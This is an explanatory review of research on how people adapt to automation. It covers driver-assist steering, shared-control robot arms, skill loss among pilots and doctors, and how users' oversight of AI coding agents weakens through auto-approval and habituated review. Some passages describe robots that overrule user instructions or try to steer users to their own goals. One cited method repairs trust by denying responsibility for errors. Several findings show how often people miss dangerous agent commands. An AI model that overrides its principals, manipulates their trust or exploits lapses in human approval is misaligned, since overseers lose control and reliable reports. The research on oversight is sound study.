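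The last two percentages seem more dramatic than the answers they are based on. About 10 percent of Tesla and General Motors owners said they would have no hands on the wheel beside the weaving pickup, compared with about 5 percent of Ford and Nissan owners. Nissan owners account for much of the gap, while Ford owners answered similarly to Tesla owners.

#### Adaptation or different owners?

The survey is cross-sectional and recorded only what people said they would do, so it can't show that anyone adapted. People also choose their cars, so someone who wants the car to do all the work may prefer a Tesla and would have given the same answers on the day of purchase. The researchers think such differences between owners probably contributed to the results.

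The last column of the table supports this explanation. Even when they imagined driving without the system, Ford and Nissan owners were more likely to say they would steer to one side on a clear road. Some of the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for this.

The pickup videos provide better evidence that the systems matter. When owners imagined passing the steady pickup without automation, an average of 48 percent in both groups said they would steer to one side. With the automation on, the average was about 30 percent for Tesla and General Motors owners and 38 percent for Ford and Nissan owners. A general habit of steering to one side would not easily explain this gap between the groups, because it appears only when the system is on. Other differences between the owners, such as how much they like to leave to a machine, could still explain it.

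Alexandra Mueller, the lead researcher, suggested in the IIHS release that drivers may be less willing to steer if they have to keep turning the system back on, though she said there could be many reasons. Most owners in every group surveyed, however, thought their system stayed on when they steered. This makes her explanation harder to accept, because drivers who avoid steering for that reason would normally have noticed that steering turns the system off. People can pick up a habit without being able to explain it, but a questionnaire is a poor way to detect one.

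An earlier survey has the same weakness. IIHS's *Despite warnings, many people treat partially automated vehicles as self-driving* reports that Super Cruise and Autopilot users were more likely than ProPILOT users to do things that took their hands off the wheel or their eyes off the road. These systems differ in other ways too. For example, only Super Cruise and Autopilot locked drivers out after repeated warnings.

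In *Partial Driving Automation Safeguards* (2024), its ratings protocol, IIHS calls for cooperative steering because a system that switches off when the driver steers might discourage drivers from staying physically involved. This precaution is reasonable, and researchers could test it by lending people identical cars, turning on cooperative steering in a random half of them, and filming the drivers in the first and eighth weeks.

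### Robots that learn what their user wants

Some assistive robot arms use joystick movements to estimate which goal on a list the user wants. They can then apply the same blending rule, usually increasing *a* as they become more certain. Surveys cited in *SARI* (Jonnavittula, Mehta and Losey, 2022) found that disabled adults who operate such arms preferred this kind of help to doing everything themselves or leaving everything to the robot.

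Problems arise when the user wants something that isn't on the robot's list of possible goals. In one of Jonnavittula and colleagues' examples, a person tried to open a drawer, but the robot had been programmed only with the positions of a notepad and a roll of tape. It became increasingly confident that the person wanted the notepad, which was next to the drawer. The person kept pushing the joystick towards the drawer while the robot steered towards the notepad, and the arm got stuck.

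The blending rule shows why. In a simple case, the person and the robot each ask for a speed proportional to the distance left to their own goal. The arm stops where the two commands cancel out:

distance from the person's goal = a × distance between the two goals

If the goals are 10 cm apart and a is 0.6, the arm stops 6 cm short of the person's goal. Pushing harder on the joystick helps only if the joystick can move further.

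SARI, the method that Jonnavittula and colleagues propose, learns from repetition instead of a list. The robot records how the user guides it and compares each new attempt with earlier ones. If the movement looks familiar, the robot's share of control, a, rises and the robot imitates what the user did before. If it looks unfamiliar, a falls and the user keeps control. The robot is most likely to confuse a new goal with an old one when the two are close together. In a later experiment, the researchers capped a at 0.6 so that people could always steer the arm.

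Ten people tested the method by reaching for a cup and opening a drawer nine times each. The robot started with no experience of either task and updated its model after every three attempts. At first, people had to guide the whole movement. After six attempts at the drawer, they spent a significantly smaller share of the time using the joystick than when they worked without help. One participant said that by the end the robot carried on correctly by itself.

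Here the robot clearly adapted to the person, but it is harder to say how the person changed. People may have used the joystick less because they trusted the robot, or because they had nothing left to correct. They rated its trustworthiness only once, after the experiment, so their ratings can't show whether trust grew as the help improved.

### Giving up a preferred goal

In mutual adaptation, the robot also tries to change the person's mind. Nikolaidis, Hsu and colleagues (2017) point out in *Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation in Shared Autonomy* that users don't always choose the best goal. A person might steer the robot arm towards a bottle that is too heavy for it. The task may fail if the robot always obeys, but the person may stop trusting a robot that never does.

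Their robot therefore estimates the user's adaptability, which is the probability that the user will switch to the robot's goal after seeing the robot move towards it. Suppose the possible values are 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, all equally likely at first, so the average estimate is 0.5. The robot moves towards its own goal, but the user keeps pushing the other way. If the joystick shows the user's goal perfectly, the estimate drops to 0.25, then to about 0.17 after the user resists a second time.

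The robot then weighs the benefit of the better goal against the penalty for disagreeing with the user. In the experiment, the better bottle was worth 11 points and the other 10, and each step of open disagreement deducted 0.32 points. Three such steps deduct 0.96 points, slightly less than the one point gained by choosing the better bottle, while four deduct 1.28. Insisting is therefore worthwhile, roughly, only if the user is likely to accept the robot's choice within three steps.

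Nikolaidis and colleagues tested this with 51 people, who used a joystick to clear two bottles from a table. Each person said which bottle they wanted to pick up first, and the researchers then made the other one the better choice. One group worked with a robot that always followed their preference, another with a robot that always went for the better bottle, and the third with the mutually adaptive robot. Everyone did the task three times.

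Of the 16 people with the adaptive robot, 12 gave up their preference and went for the other bottle at least once, and nine did so in the final trial. Only two of the 17 people with the obedient robot changed goals, so the adaptive robot's behaviour probably caused most of the switching. However, at least three people went along with the adaptive robot in an earlier trial but returned to their own choice in the last one.

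Trust in the adaptive robot averaged 3.94 out of 5, significantly higher than trust in the robot that ignored people's wishes and not significantly different from trust in the one that always obeyed. With 16 or 17 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a moderate loss of trust. Participants rated their trust only once, at the end, so the results don't show whether it dipped when the robot first resisted.

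People can easily give up a preference for which of two bottles to pick up first. The researchers had also told people in these two groups that the robot had "a mind of its own" and might not follow their inputs. Someone may hold out longer over how a robot brings food to their mouth. The method also assumes that the robot's goal is the better one. If it isn't, the robot's persistence will lead an adaptable user to a worse result, much as bad advice does in automation bias.

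### A robot that tries to keep its user's trust

*Trust-Preserved Human-Robot Shared Autonomy enabled by Bayesian Relational Event Modeling* (Li and Zhang, 2023) applies a similar idea to robots that sometimes refuse instructions. In its simulated rescue game, one person and two robots search damaged buildings for victims. Only the robots can detect a gas leak, which may cause an explosion, so the person might order a robot to a building while it is on its way to deal with the leak.

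Li and Zhang define a robot's autonomy as the probability that it sticks to its own plan when given a conflicting instruction. Their method estimates a person's trust from the messages they send and sets the robot's autonomy accordingly. For example, someone who distrusts a robot may keep asking what it is doing. At the start, or when trust seems to have dropped, the robots become obedient and also try to raise trust, for instance by explaining that they have detected a danger.

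Sixteen students played six trials with two versions of the game. In the comparison version, each robot's autonomy stayed at a level based on the trust the student had reported after practice games. With the trust-preserving method, the teams avoided an explosion in almost every trial, significantly more often than in the comparison version. The students also sent fewer commands and gave the robots higher ratings for trust. All 16 preferred the trust-preserving version, although two said that people should still be able to override the robots or stop using them.

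The students were therefore willing to let robots overrule them, at least in a game where the robots had better information. The experiment can't show whether the changing level of autonomy or the explanations made the difference, because the trust-preserving version had both. The drop in commands is also hard to interpret, because people who have just heard an explanation have less to ask about.

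High trust is useful here because the robots are right about the gas. If they were wrong, a method for restoring trust could keep it too high. Li and Zhang's list of ways to repair trust includes denying responsibility for an error, which would help people calibrate their trust only if the denial were true.

*Do it my way!* (Kapoor, Chu and Chen, 2023) lends some support to the two students who wanted an override. The study recruited 17 people to try a simulated feeding robot. Their trust averaged 2.37 out of 5 when they had no control over the robot and 3.30 when they could stop it. Letting them adjust the arm's position as well raised the average only to 3.47, so most of the benefit came from the stop button. The study compared types of control, so it doesn't show how trust changes with experience.

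### How long people spend with these robots

Rhim and colleagues point out that most experiments on trust in robots use a single session. The experiments described here are also short. People cleared the table three times, practised each new task with the learning arm nine times, and played six trials of the rescue game. SARI opens with the example of someone who has spent several weeks using a robot arm to open a fridge, but its participants did not live with the arm.

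In *Fast Adaptation with Meta-Reinforcement Learning for Trust Modelling in Human-Robot Interaction*, Gao, Sibirtseva and colleagues (2019) measured trust more often than most studies do. Participants worked with a robot to escape from a virtual maze in four sessions of three runs each, and answered questions about trust after every session. A robot designed to adapt faster seemed more trustworthy to them and changed how their trust developed. But participants had to follow fixed rules, such as always needing the second key, so that the robot could learn a consistent pattern, and this left them little freedom to adapt to the robot.

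Someone who uses an assistive arm, a powered wheelchair or an exoskeleton every day has that freedom and much more time. A user who gives way to the robot over a bottle three times in an afternoon might be tired of giving way by the fourth week, or might have forgotten having a preference.

The robot would change over that time too. In simulations with up to 20 goals, SARI's accuracy stayed about the same as goals were added. With more complicated skills, such as pushing a bowl or stabbing a piece of fruit, its help got worse as it learned more of them, up to eight, possibly because different skills involve similar arm positions. A user could therefore find that the robot gets better at opening the fridge in the first month, then becomes less reliable as they teach it other kitchen tasks.

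## Loss of skill and the ability to take over

People who leave a task to a machine get less practice at it, which matters if they later have to do it themselves. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, described this problem in industrial plants. Designers automate whatever they can and leave operators with the rest, including taking over when something goes wrong. Operators then have to handle rare, difficult cases without the practice that everyday work would have given them.

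Taking over is also harder than everyday control. Something has usually gone wrong by then, so the operator may have to take unusual actions quickly. Automation can hide a fault until it is serious. If a tank is leaking, for example, an automatic controller may keep the level steady by opening the inlet valve further and further. The operator sees a normal level until the valve can't open any more. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may need the greatest investment in training.

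Her paper distinguishes several things an operator can lose, which may fade at different speeds. It doesn't measure how quickly skills fade.

### Hand skill, knowledge and awareness

Hand skill is the ability to control the plant smoothly. An experienced operator can move the plant's output quickly to a new level with a few adjustments. A beginner overshoots, corrects too much and overshoots the other way. Bainbridge wrote that physical skills get worse without use, so an expert who has spent a long time only watching may control the plant like a beginner. They may also struggle to tell whether a fault or their own clumsy correction is making the plant respond oddly.

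Diagnosing a fault takes knowledge of how the process behaves, and people find that knowledge harder to recall if they seldom use it. Bainbridge also argued that operators acquire this knowledge by trying things and seeing what happens, so classroom lessons are a poor substitute.

The third loss is awareness of the present situation. Bainbridge noted that operators of manually controlled plants might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who suddenly has to take over from automation lacks this knowledge, however skilled they are. The officers of the *Royal Majesty* didn't know where their ship was, though they probably still knew how to navigate.

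People can lose and regain awareness within minutes, while the other two losses take much longer. A single bad takeover therefore doesn't show that someone has lost a skill, because they may have needed more time to look around.

### What airline pilots forget

In a 1971 study, Mengelkoch and colleagues trained pilots to fly by instruments, then tested them again after four months without flying. The pilots' hand skills held up well if they had learned them thoroughly, but their cognitive skills, such as remembering procedures and picturing the aircraft's position, got significantly worse.

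Airline pilots fly regularly, but computers do much of the work. For *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 Boeing 747-400 pilots in a simulator. On average, the pilots had flown 17,844 hours in their careers and 623 in the past year. Eleven said they at least sometimes switched off the autopilot to practise. Only two also switched off the flight director, which shows the pilot what control movements to make. None practised navigating by radio beacons without the flight computer.

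#### Flying by hand

The pilots' hand skills were mostly intact. On the arrival, they missed 7 of 48 assigned speeds by more than 10 knots when flying without the autopilot or flight director, and 4 of 48 when the automation did the flying. This difference was not significant.

The pilots had more trouble during the missed approach, in which a pilot abandons a landing and climbs away. They missed 12 of 32 assigned speeds with the flight director on, but 2 with it off. If lost hand skill had been the main problem, they should have done worse without the flight director.

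#### Navigating and finding faults

When pilots had to navigate without the flight computer, only one of the 16 made no significant errors. Fifteen tuned the radio beacon correctly, and 15 reached it, so most remembered how to use the equipment. But later, seven misjudged the point at which they had to abandon the landing, six then flew the wrong heading, and three descended below the minimum altitude. Many of these errors seem to come from a loss of awareness, because the pilots had a chart but did not keep checking their position on it.

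The researchers also made three instruments fail and switched off the system that normally announces such failures. The table shows how many of the 16 pilots did each thing.

| Failure | Said something was wrong | Checked other instruments | Diagnosed the problem | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altimeter lagged | 16 | 11 | 13 | 12 left their assigned altitude |
| Heading indicator was wrong | 15 | 10 | 9 | 6 left their assigned heading |
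| All airspeed readings were wrong | 16 | 15 | 15 | 15 triggered the stall warning |

Nearly all the pilots noticed the faults, but many then followed the faulty instrument. After the first stall warning, 14 lowered the nose and only five increased thrust. Half the pilots went on to trigger the warning at least four times. Pilots who said they sometimes practised dealing with puzzling instrument readings did no better.

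These results fit the 1971 study, but they don't show that anyone got worse, because nobody had given the same pilots these tests years earlier. The tasks were also hard, because most of the pilots didn't know the airport and the copilot, who was working with the researchers, did not point out mistakes. Testing pilots who still navigate by radio beacons every week would show how many of the errors come from lack of practice.

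Casner and colleagues suspect that pilots keep their cognitive skills if they follow what the automation is doing. The researchers asked pilots every two minutes or so what they were thinking about, and those whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (correlation 0.56). This could mean that years of daydreaming had weakened their skills, but daydreaming in the simulator would also make a pilot miss things on that particular flight.

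### Doctors who worked with AI

Data from four Polish clinics provide the before-and-after comparison that the pilot study lacks. In a colonoscopy, a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera, partly to find adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen.

In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the clinics introduced the software with those done without it in the three months after. In the second period, the software came on automatically on some days and stayed off on others, so the same doctors worked both with and without it. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

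Before the software arrived, the doctors found at least one adenoma or cancer in 226 of 795 patients, or 28.4 percent. Afterwards they found one in 145 of 648, or 22.4 percent. The 95 percent confidence interval for the drop runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so the drop is unlikely to be due to chance alone, but its size is uncertain.

#### Other explanations for the drop

The study was observational, and the clinics' workload also changed. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, so the clinics could take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations, including those done with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. Busier doctors may have inspected each bowel more quickly, and the researchers had no record of how long the inspections took.

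The new patients may also have had fewer adenomas to find. The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex, but they didn't know why more than a third of the patients were being examined. Even with AI, doctors found adenomas in 25.3 percent of patients in the second period, below the original 28.4 percent. This could be due to a change in patients, a loss of skill that the software only partly made up for, or chance.

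The drop was also uneven. The detection rate of the five female doctors fell from 37.5 to 22.4 percent. The rate of the 14 male doctors fell from 25.2 to 22.4 percent, a drop that could easily be due to chance. The two clinics with the highest initial rates had the largest drops. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this could be regression to the mean. An unusually high rate is often partly due to luck, so the next one tends to be closer to average.

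*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) adds that two other measures did not fall significantly, and argues that this is hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill. The objection is weak for the first measure, the average number of adenomas found per examination. It fell from 0.54 to 0.43, about the same proportion as the main result, and narrowly missed significance. The second measure, the number of advanced adenomas, hardly changed. This is reassuring for patients, but it doesn't rule out a loss of skill, because a doctor whose attention had slipped might still notice the more obvious growths.

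Even if AI caused the drop, the doctors may have kept their skill but searched less carefully because they had got used to the software's help. In a letter published under the same title as the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) suggest "skill reallocation", in which doctors practise spotting polyps less and put more effort into other parts of the examination. The study did not measure how the doctors divided their effort. Replying to this and other letters, the Polish researchers described their work as hypothesis-generating and called for properly designed trials.

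#### Later studies found no decline

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors before they used AI, while they used it and after the researchers took it away. The study covered 5,013 colonoscopies and measured how often doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
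|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's rate after AI differed significantly from its rate before. For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp afterwards were 0.93 times the earlier odds (confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12). The Polish study's adjusted estimate of 0.69 lies below that interval, so a drop that large seems unlikely in Norway, though a smaller one is possible.

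However, the experienced Norwegian doctors' results may not be a strong test of skill loss. AI did not improve their detection rate, so they may never have relied on it much. The inexperienced doctors clearly benefited from it, but three of them performed only 14, 17 and 25 examinations in the last phase. They were also still gaining experience, which could hide a small loss of skill.

Pedersen and colleagues point out that when the researchers measured the Polish doctors' unaided work, the doctors were still using AI on other days. Any harm might therefore disappear once doctors stop using the software.

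However, Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, found no decline among doctors who also worked both with and without AI. Their hospital put AI in half of its examination rooms, and adenoma detection without it held steady over three years. In that time, the doctors could have improved for other reasons, which could mask a loss of skill. In *Reply to Henry and East* (2026), the team wrote that studies of the question differ too much in length, patients and methods to settle it.

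### Failing to learn and losing a skill

Bainbridge reported a concern that the first automated plants were relying on skills their operators had learned under manual control, and that later generations would never acquire those skills. Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, similarly distinguishes using existing expertise from forming new expertise. Most experiments with AI assistants concern the formation of new expertise.

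Fan reviews a trial by Bastani and colleagues in which about 1,000 high-school students practised mathematics. Students with an ordinary GPT-4 tutor did 48 percent better on the practice problems than students without AI, but 17 percent worse on a later exam taken without the tutor. Students whose tutor gave hints instead of solutions did even better on the practice problems, and did not do detectably worse on the exam than those who had practised without AI.

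Professionals can also fail to learn. Shen and Tamkin found that software engineers who used AI while learning an unfamiliar programming library scored 17 percent lower on a quiz about it than those who did not. The engineers who used AI may still have been as good at their usual work as before.

AI can sometimes help people learn. In an experiment by Contractor and Reyes, access to an AI assistant raised people's scores on later tests taken without it, and most of the gain remained a week later. People who used the assistant to explain concepts gained the most, but they chose to use it that way, so they may simply have been keener to learn.

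#### Fifteen minutes and several years

In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), by Liu and colleagues, people solved arithmetic and reading problems with AI for 10 to 15 minutes and then lost access to it. They did worse than people who had never had it, and gave up more often. They probably made less effort rather than lost skill, since adults don't forget arithmetic in 15 minutes. Like the after-effects of a guiding steering wheel, this may wear off quickly. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) makes the general point that such experiments do not by themselves establish lasting skill loss.

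Longer records exist, but most also concern learning. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) followed 10,419 users of a competitive programming website from 2018 to 2025. According to Fan's summary, signs of reliance on AI predicted smaller gains in skill among people who used it in place of practice, but not among those who used it to support their practice. Smaller gains are not a loss of skill, and the study did not assign anyone to either way of working.

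To show that an existing skill has faded, researchers need to test people without AI before they start using it and again months later. The colonoscopy studies come closest to this, and their results conflict.

### How lost skill could lead to more reliance

Losing skill could create a loop, because self-confidence affects whether people hand over a task. People who use the machine practise less, so their skill weakens. They then feel less confident and use the machine even more.

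Suppose a pilot rates their confidence in flying by hand at 80 out of 100 and their trust in the autopilot at 75, so they prefer to fly by hand. A new schedule leaves them no chance to do so for several months, and their confidence drops to 70. When the schedule changes back, they prefer the autopilot, so they get no practice and their confidence keeps falling. A colleague with the same trust in the autopilot but a starting confidence of 90 would drop to 80 and go back to flying by hand. With these made-up numbers, the same interruption has a lasting effect on one pilot and a temporary effect on the other.

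The loop depends on people noticing that their skills have declined. A pilot whose skill fades while their confidence stays at 80 will keep taking over, and may do it badly. Some people also resist losing practice. Bainbridge knew of an automated plant where managers had to be present at night, or the operators would switch it to manual. She thought operators valued their skill partly because they knew they could take over if necessary.

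No study seems to have shown the full loop in the same people. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) covers one link over a short period. In its logic-puzzle experiment, people who used AI more, particularly those who did less of their own reasoning, tended to develop less skill at solving puzzles without it. The colonoscopy studies in Poland and Norway measured unaided performance repeatedly, but when doctors used AI depended largely on the calendar or the study plan. Any who lost confidence could not choose to use it more often, so these studies could not have detected the whole loop.

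The closest attempt is *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (Hümmer, Durner and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed students and staff at a German university in three waves over six months. Daily use of AI rose from 52.4 to 95.7 percent, and Hümmer and colleagues report a decline in participants' confidence that they could prove ChatGPT's solutions to harder problems were correct. The loop, however, depends instead on people's confidence in doing the work themselves. Participants could also use ChatGPT on the test problems, so their scores don't show whether their own skill had changed. The waves had only 21, 36 and 23 participants, some people left while others joined, and there was no comparison group.

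## How people's oversight of AI agents changes with use

Logs from AI coding agents are unusually detailed records of how people supervise a machine. They show which actions users approved and when they interrupted, sometimes over hundreds of sessions. The 1993 flight simulation had a known set of gauge faults, but these logs have no such list of the agent's mistakes, so researchers can't use them to measure directly how many mistakes people miss. A few experiments plant mistakes on purpose, but these experiments are short.

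### How a coding agent shares control

A user gives an agent a goal, such as fixing a login page. The agent reads files, edits code, runs commands and uses the results to choose its next step. It continues until it finishes, it stops to ask a question, or the user interrupts it. Researchers call this stretch of work a turn.

The user can step in at several points. The agent may present a plan for approval before it starts and ask permission for individual actions, such as running a shell command, as it works. The user can also interrupt at any time or check the code at the end. Most of this is supervisory control. With full auto-approval, the agent stops asking permission for individual actions, but the user can still interrupt it and check its work.

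Reviewing an agent's finished code can miss harmful actions, because a command can delete data or expose a password without leaving any trace in the code. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61 percent often approved at least one type of action without looking closely, compared with 67 percent of the other developers. The difference was not statistically significant.

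### More auto-approval and more interruptions

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports how people used Claude Code in late 2025 and early 2026. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approval in about 20 percent of them. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40 percent. Interruptions also rose, from 5 percent of turns among people with around 10 sessions to about 9 percent among more experienced users.

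The rise in auto-approval could mean that the loop of learned carelessness is making users more complacent. Anthropic instead thinks that experienced users let the agent work and step in when something needs correcting. The interruptions support this explanation, because people who have stopped paying attention have little reason to interrupt.

However, more interruptions don't necessarily mean more oversight. A user who approves each action can stop a bad one by refusing permission, while a user who auto-approves has to interrupt. Suppose someone refuses permission in 8 of 100 turns and interrupts in another 5. After switching to auto-approval, they interrupt in 9 of 100. Their interruptions have almost doubled, but they now step in 9 times instead of 13.

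Many interruptions also have little to do with catching mistakes. Users most often interrupted to give the agent missing technical information or corrections, which accounted for 32 percent of interruptions. Another 17 percent happened because the agent was slow, had stopped responding or was doing too much. Others happened because the user already had enough help or wanted to do the next step themselves. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may also interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks.

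The survey by Wu and colleagues gives some reason to doubt that people who delegate more to AI agents make up for it with other checks. Developers who gave agents more autonomy tended to approve more actions without close review and were no more likely to use safeguards such as restricting what the agent could access. But 57 percent of all respondents said they watched the agent's output and intervened when needed, which is also a check.

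#### Did the same people change?

Anthropic compared accounts by number of completed sessions rather than following a fixed group of people. The auto-approval figures cover only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by publication in February had averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have differed from other users from the start.

The share of users who auto-approve can rise with experience even if nobody changes their behaviour. For example, if 20 of 100 new users always auto-approve and 80 never do, and 8 of the 20 and 12 of the 80 go on to complete 750 sessions, 40 percent of the experienced users will auto-approve. Some people probably did change, since Claude Code required manual approval by default at the time and users had to switch to auto-approve themselves. But a person who switches in the first week because the prompts are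 annoying does not necessarily trust the agent more.

Interruptions were steadier in an independent dataset, *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026), which contains almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to publish their logs. Users interrupted 4.5 percent of turns in the Claude Code sessions, and this rate was stable over the eight months of data. This doesn't contradict the finding that users interrupt more as they gain experience, because the researchers measured change by date and new users kept joining.

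These developers usually objected after the agent had finished. They corrected it, rejected its work or reported a failure in about 46 percent of their prompts. They did so about as often in sessions where the agent wrote more than 99 percent of the committed code as in other sessions. An automatic scanner found that code from the sessions where the agent wrote nearly everything introduced 0.47 security flaws per 1,000 lines, compared with 0.12 in sessions where people wrote all the committed code. Differences between the projects may explain some of the gap, but the developers' frequent objections did not catch every flaw.

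To find out whether experienced users have become complacent, researchers would need to measure how many known mistakes the same people catch in their tenth session and in their 750th. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests another sign of complacency, a drop in review time while the approval rate stays the same.

### Why people approve almost every request

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reported that users approved 97 percent of requests for permission to take a single action but rejected 39 percent of the plans the agent presented. Anthropic takes the high approval rate as a sign that many people click without reading.

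Users may well approve commands without reading them carefully, but the approval rate alone can't show it. Most commands are routine, so a user who reads every request carefully would also approve nearly all of them. Plans involve many choices, and a user may reject a plan because they want something slightly different. The 39 percent figure for plans does show that people don't automatically agree to whatever the agent proposes.

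Whether it is sensible to approve an agent's requests without reading them depends on how rare and how harmful the dangerous ones are. Suppose 1 request in 10,000 is dangerous and reading each one takes ten seconds. A user would spend about 28 hours reading for every dangerous request they found. This is worthwhile if the agent could delete a company's customer records, but probably not if it is working on a copy that the user can easily replace.

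People can save time by reading only the riskier requests, and many say they do. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, 107 of whom answered questions about permissions. In the survey, 77 percent said they looked more carefully at requests to write, delete or gain greater privileges. About 48 percent said they read requests carefully, and 21 percent said they approved by default.

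About a third (34 percent) said they had become less careful over time. Their answers relied on memory and don't show how large the change was. One interviewee found skipping the checks appealing because "every 10 seconds I have to click something".

Many users avoid some permission requests by giving permission in advance. According to Anthropic, 49.5 percent of active command-line users in June 2026 had written a rule allowing the agent to run certain shell commands without asking. That share was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that bypassed all permission requests.

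Users can read every word of an agent's request and still miss the danger. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files. In 80 of them, the user had switched on automatic approval. In 31, the user had approved a request that did not make its effects clear. For example, a request to run a file called "setup.py" looks routine, but the file can contain any instructions.

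### One dangerous command

Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor to find out whether people would notice an obvious danger. The testers worked with the agent in a test environment and knew someone was evaluating them, but not what the study was about. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command. The command never ran, even if the tester approved it.

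Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused the request. The share was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. Similarly, in Molloy and Parasuraman's experiment, people were more likely to miss a single automation failure when it came late in the session.

Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the 17 and 5 percent figures come from different people. If the testers who clicked fastest also got through the most requests, the late group would include more of them. Tiredness could also explain some of the drop, as it could in the earlier monitoring experiments. The result is still consistent with people learning within a session that requests are safe to approve.

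The testers also had less to lose than ordinary users by approving a command to delete files, because they were not working on their own code. The 13.6 percent may therefore underestimate how often people would stop such a command at work.

Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it published the study to support its decision to make auto mode, which includes automated review, the default on several subscription plans from 14 August 2026. The count may still be right, but an independent repeat of the study with people working on their own projects would be more convincing.

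People can do much better when they expect danger. Wauters (2026), in *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*, analysed more than 40,000 plays of a timed browser game in which people approved or denied an AI agent's commands. Players knew to look for threats, which made up about 34 percent of the commands. The average player missed one threat in three, but players missed only 12 percent of the most obviously destructive commands.

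The players and testers saw different commands, and many of the players came from a technology news site. Even so, the size of the difference suggests that most testers missed the danger because they weren't looking for it, not because they couldn't have recognised it. Being suspicious also led players to block safe commands. Although 35 percent of players caught every threat, only 21 percent did so without blocking more than a fifth of the safe commands.

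### The same people over several months

Code review provides longer records of the same people. On many software projects, someone who wants to change the code submits a pull request, which another developer reviews before the change goes in. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people for up to seven months in 2025. Each person had reviewed at least ten pull requests from AI agents.

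Between the first and second halves of each person's reviews, the overall approval rate rose from 30.1 to 36.8 percent. Of the reviewers, 52 percent became more approving, 28 percent became less so and the rest did not change. Reviewers also wrote fewer comments on specific lines of code, averaging 1.01 per review in their earliest reviews and 0.79 in their latest.

In January, reviewers on these projects approved agents' pull requests less often than people's. By June, they approved the agents' requests about 10 percentage points more often. The reviewers did not seem to have become more lenient in general.

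Yu and colleagues consider three explanations: reviewers had good reason to trust the agents more, had too much work, or had got into the habit of approving. They think the fall in comments points to habit. But reviewers would also have less to comment on if the agents' code got better, and all four main agents received updates that year. The study did not measure code quality, so it can't distinguish careless approval from justified approval.

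The median delay before a review also rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours. The requests may just have waited longer in a queue, so the time between a request and its approval is a poor measure of attention.

*Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?* (Awan, 2026) compared the work of 669 developers before and after agents arrived on their projects. Their reviews became faster, less detailed and more permissive, but so did those of 228 developers on projects without agent activity, which weakens the case that agents caused the change. The developers who worked with agents also wrote longer descriptions of their changes and tested their code somewhat more.

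Yu and colleagues and Awan studied the same collection of agents' pull requests. Yu and colleagues found that people came to treat agents' code differently from other people's code. Awan's results suggest that reviewing became less thorough even where agents were not submitting code. Some developers in the comparison group may have used AI assistants privately, which would make any effect of AI harder to see.

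Surveys that return to the same people are rarer. *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (2026) surveyed developers twice, about six months apart. One developer recalled using the tools "a lot more cautiously with a lot more fact checking" at the start. Others said they were spending more of their time checking for errors and security problems.

Developers may also be unaware of how their work has changed. *Evolving with AI* (2026) combined two years of activity logs from 800 developers with a survey of 62. AI users reported higher productivity but little other change, while the logs showed them writing and editing more, and increasingly switching between tasks and bringing in code from elsewhere. This mismatch is a reason to be careful with the finding that a third of people think they check less, although it doesn't show that these developers checked less.

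### Mistakes that nobody points out

In Parasuraman and Manzey's model of complacency, a failure makes people check more, but only if they notice it. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 36 people who each completed six programming tasks with an agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, failed an automatic check in two, and passed the check despite containing a mistake in the other two. Participants were told that passing the check did not guarantee correct code.

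Participants fixed 28 of the 71 hidden mistakes. In 79 percent of the cases where they missed one, they rated their confidence in their work at 4 or 5 out of 5. After the first three tasks, the researchers showed participants how their code had really performed. The share of hidden mistakes they fixed then rose from 28 to 51 percent, although practice may have helped too.

A single success may undo much of the extra caution people show after seeing an AI agent fail. Participants fixed a hidden mistake in 12 of 24 cases when it came immediately after a task with a visible failure, but in only 1 of 11 when there was one correct task in between. Those 11 cases came from six people, so the size of the difference is very uncertain.

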